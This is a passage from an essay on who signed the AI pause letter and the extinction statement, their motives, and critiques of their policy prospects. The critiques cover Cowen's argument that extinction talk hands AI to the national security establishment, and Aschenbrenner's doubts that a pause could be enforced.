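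These motives should lead people to act differently. If a company only wants to advertise, it gains from a warning but loses from a pause, so it should sign statements that commit it to nothing. A company that is behind its competitors should want a pause that binds the leader. The best-known signatories fit this pattern fairly well. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement on extinction but not the pause letter, while Musk and Mostaque, who had reason to want time to catch up, signed the letter.

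*AI #6* estimates that at most three companies could have trained a system stronger than GPT-4 within the six months: Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI with Microsoft. Everyone else could sign without giving anything up, but most individual signers also had nothing to gain. A professor of psychiatry, for example, would not have made money from a pause on GPT-5. Some advocates and slowdown supporters have made real sacrifices. Hinton gave up his job at Google so that he could speak freely, and Coxon left Anthropic. An employee with shares in a frontier company would probably lose money if AI slowed down.

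Bender could rightly answer that people can spread a company's advertising without being paid. But that suspicion is about the effect of the warnings, and a warning that works as advertising could still be sincere and true.

Even when an advocate clearly gains, the motive affects only how far to trust that person's word. A locksmith has a reason to exaggerate burglary, but crime figures can show whether he does. No such figures exist for extinction by AI, so people rely on testimony, and motives seem to matter much more. The same caution applies to executives who say AI is safe, since they also have a motive to sell it.

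### What a narrow group overlooks

The advocates' backgrounds are much better evidence about what they may have missed. *Doing EA Better*, a critique of effective altruism from inside the movement, cites research on collective intelligence to argue that groups judge better when they are diverse and open to many sources, and that effective altruists are too alike and too insular. It quotes Cowen's observation that hardly anyone associated with the Future Fund had seen the existential risk to the fund itself. The fund, a charity that gave money to reduce existential risks, was financed by FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022.

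That is a good joke and a fair warning, although professional investors with no interest in effective altruism also missed the trouble at FTX. The episode shows that people who think hard about disaster can overlook an ordinary one, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about AI.

Cowen's examples of what the advocates leave out are more useful. In the Star Tribune he asked for a cost-benefit analysis that counts the disasters AI might prevent, such as an asteroid strike, and the diseases it might cure. He also found that advocates engaged little with the economic argument that freeing up labour has been one of the main sources of material progress. A treaty inspector could ask about cheating, and a historian might ask how often governments give up emergency powers on time. All these questions are about whether a pause would work or do more good than harm, and advocates could get them all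 wrong even if AI were as dangerous as they believe.

More varied signatures won't correct such mistakes unless the new signatories can change the proposal. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, were able to change Harvard's 1976 plan for a recombinant DNA laboratory. The city council halted the riskier experiments while a board of residents studied them. The board included a Catholic nun, a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor, and none of its members worked in the field. After months of hearing scientists on both sides, they found no danger that the biologists had missed, but decided that the work could go ahead with some precautions beyond the federal ones. The city adopted their advice in 1977, so the decision came from people who had nothing to gain from the research.

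### Congress and the security establishment

Cowen's June 2023 column was about political prospects, which depend partly on who signs, whether or not the signers are right. A car dealer in Ohio adds almost nothing to our knowledge of AI, but a member of Congress may care more about his signature than Hinton's. Cowen also faulted the extinction statement for having no accompanying policy paper. If scientists saw a large asteroid heading for Earth, he wrote, they would surely have specific proposals for deflecting it.

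Cowen's more original argument was that the word "extinction" would bring in the wrong officials. Merely mentioning Social Security helps the Democrats, he argued, because voters trust them more on that issue, even if a Republican has the better point. He told readers of Marginal Revolution that the national security establishment "owns" existential risk in the same way, so the more people talk about doomsday, the more AI becomes a national security matter. In the column, he predicted that security officials would push aside the more mundane regulators. These officials give priority to defeating foreign adversaries and doubt that anyone would police an agreement with China or Russia. If they come to believe that AI can be immensely powerful, they will insist that America's must always be superior. Cowen concluded that the "Doomsters" were in practice the greatest accelerationists.

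He could have cited the atomic bomb. The Star Tribune column recalls that Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939 in favour of nuclear weapons and said in 1954 that the world would be better off without them. The 1939 letter warned that Germany might build the bomb, and it helped start the American project. Leo Szilard, who had drafted much of the letter, wrote the Franck Report with six others in 1945. By then Germany had surrendered without coming close to a bomb, and the officials the scientists had alarmed would not let them slow the project.

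Cowen's prediction has come partly true. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 put speed ahead of perfect alignment. But talk of extinction may have had little to do with that. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, five months before the pause letter. Armies want AI that finds targets faster than the enemy's, whether or not anyone thinks AI could end the world, so security officials would probably have taken over much of the subject anyway.

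Aschenbrenner accepted the security framing and argued that if AI will be the most powerful weapon ever made, America must both beat China and be sure it can control the weapon, as it must with nuclear missiles. He recalled Cold War stories of false alarms, including one in which geese nearly set off an American launch. Security officials have professional reasons to take this need for control seriously. Those surveyed in 2026 were split almost evenly between speed and safety, and most wanted arms control for AI-enabled weapons.

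People who want a pause may still fail to get one. Aschenbrenner argues that arms control holds when a cheater can't gain much by breaking the agreement. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so a few secret ones would not have changed the balance. But AI gets cheaper to build every year, and if the leading companies halted, a rogue developer could soon overtake them. He therefore thought the six-month pause would achieve little, although he could imagine a later moment when a temporary halt was both necessary and feasible. This is a more serious difficulty for pause advocates than the absence of clergy, because it would remain even if clergy signed.

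According to *AI #6*, Scott Alexander replied to Cowen that such obstacles don't affect whether building a highly capable AI is dangerous. If security officials care more about beating China than about the climate, and China won't stop burning coal, climate change is harder to prevent but just as real. In Marginal Revolution, Cowen advised people worried about AI to try copyright and libel instead. That might keep AI with the ordinary regulators for longer, but copyright lawsuits would do little about the danger that worries them.
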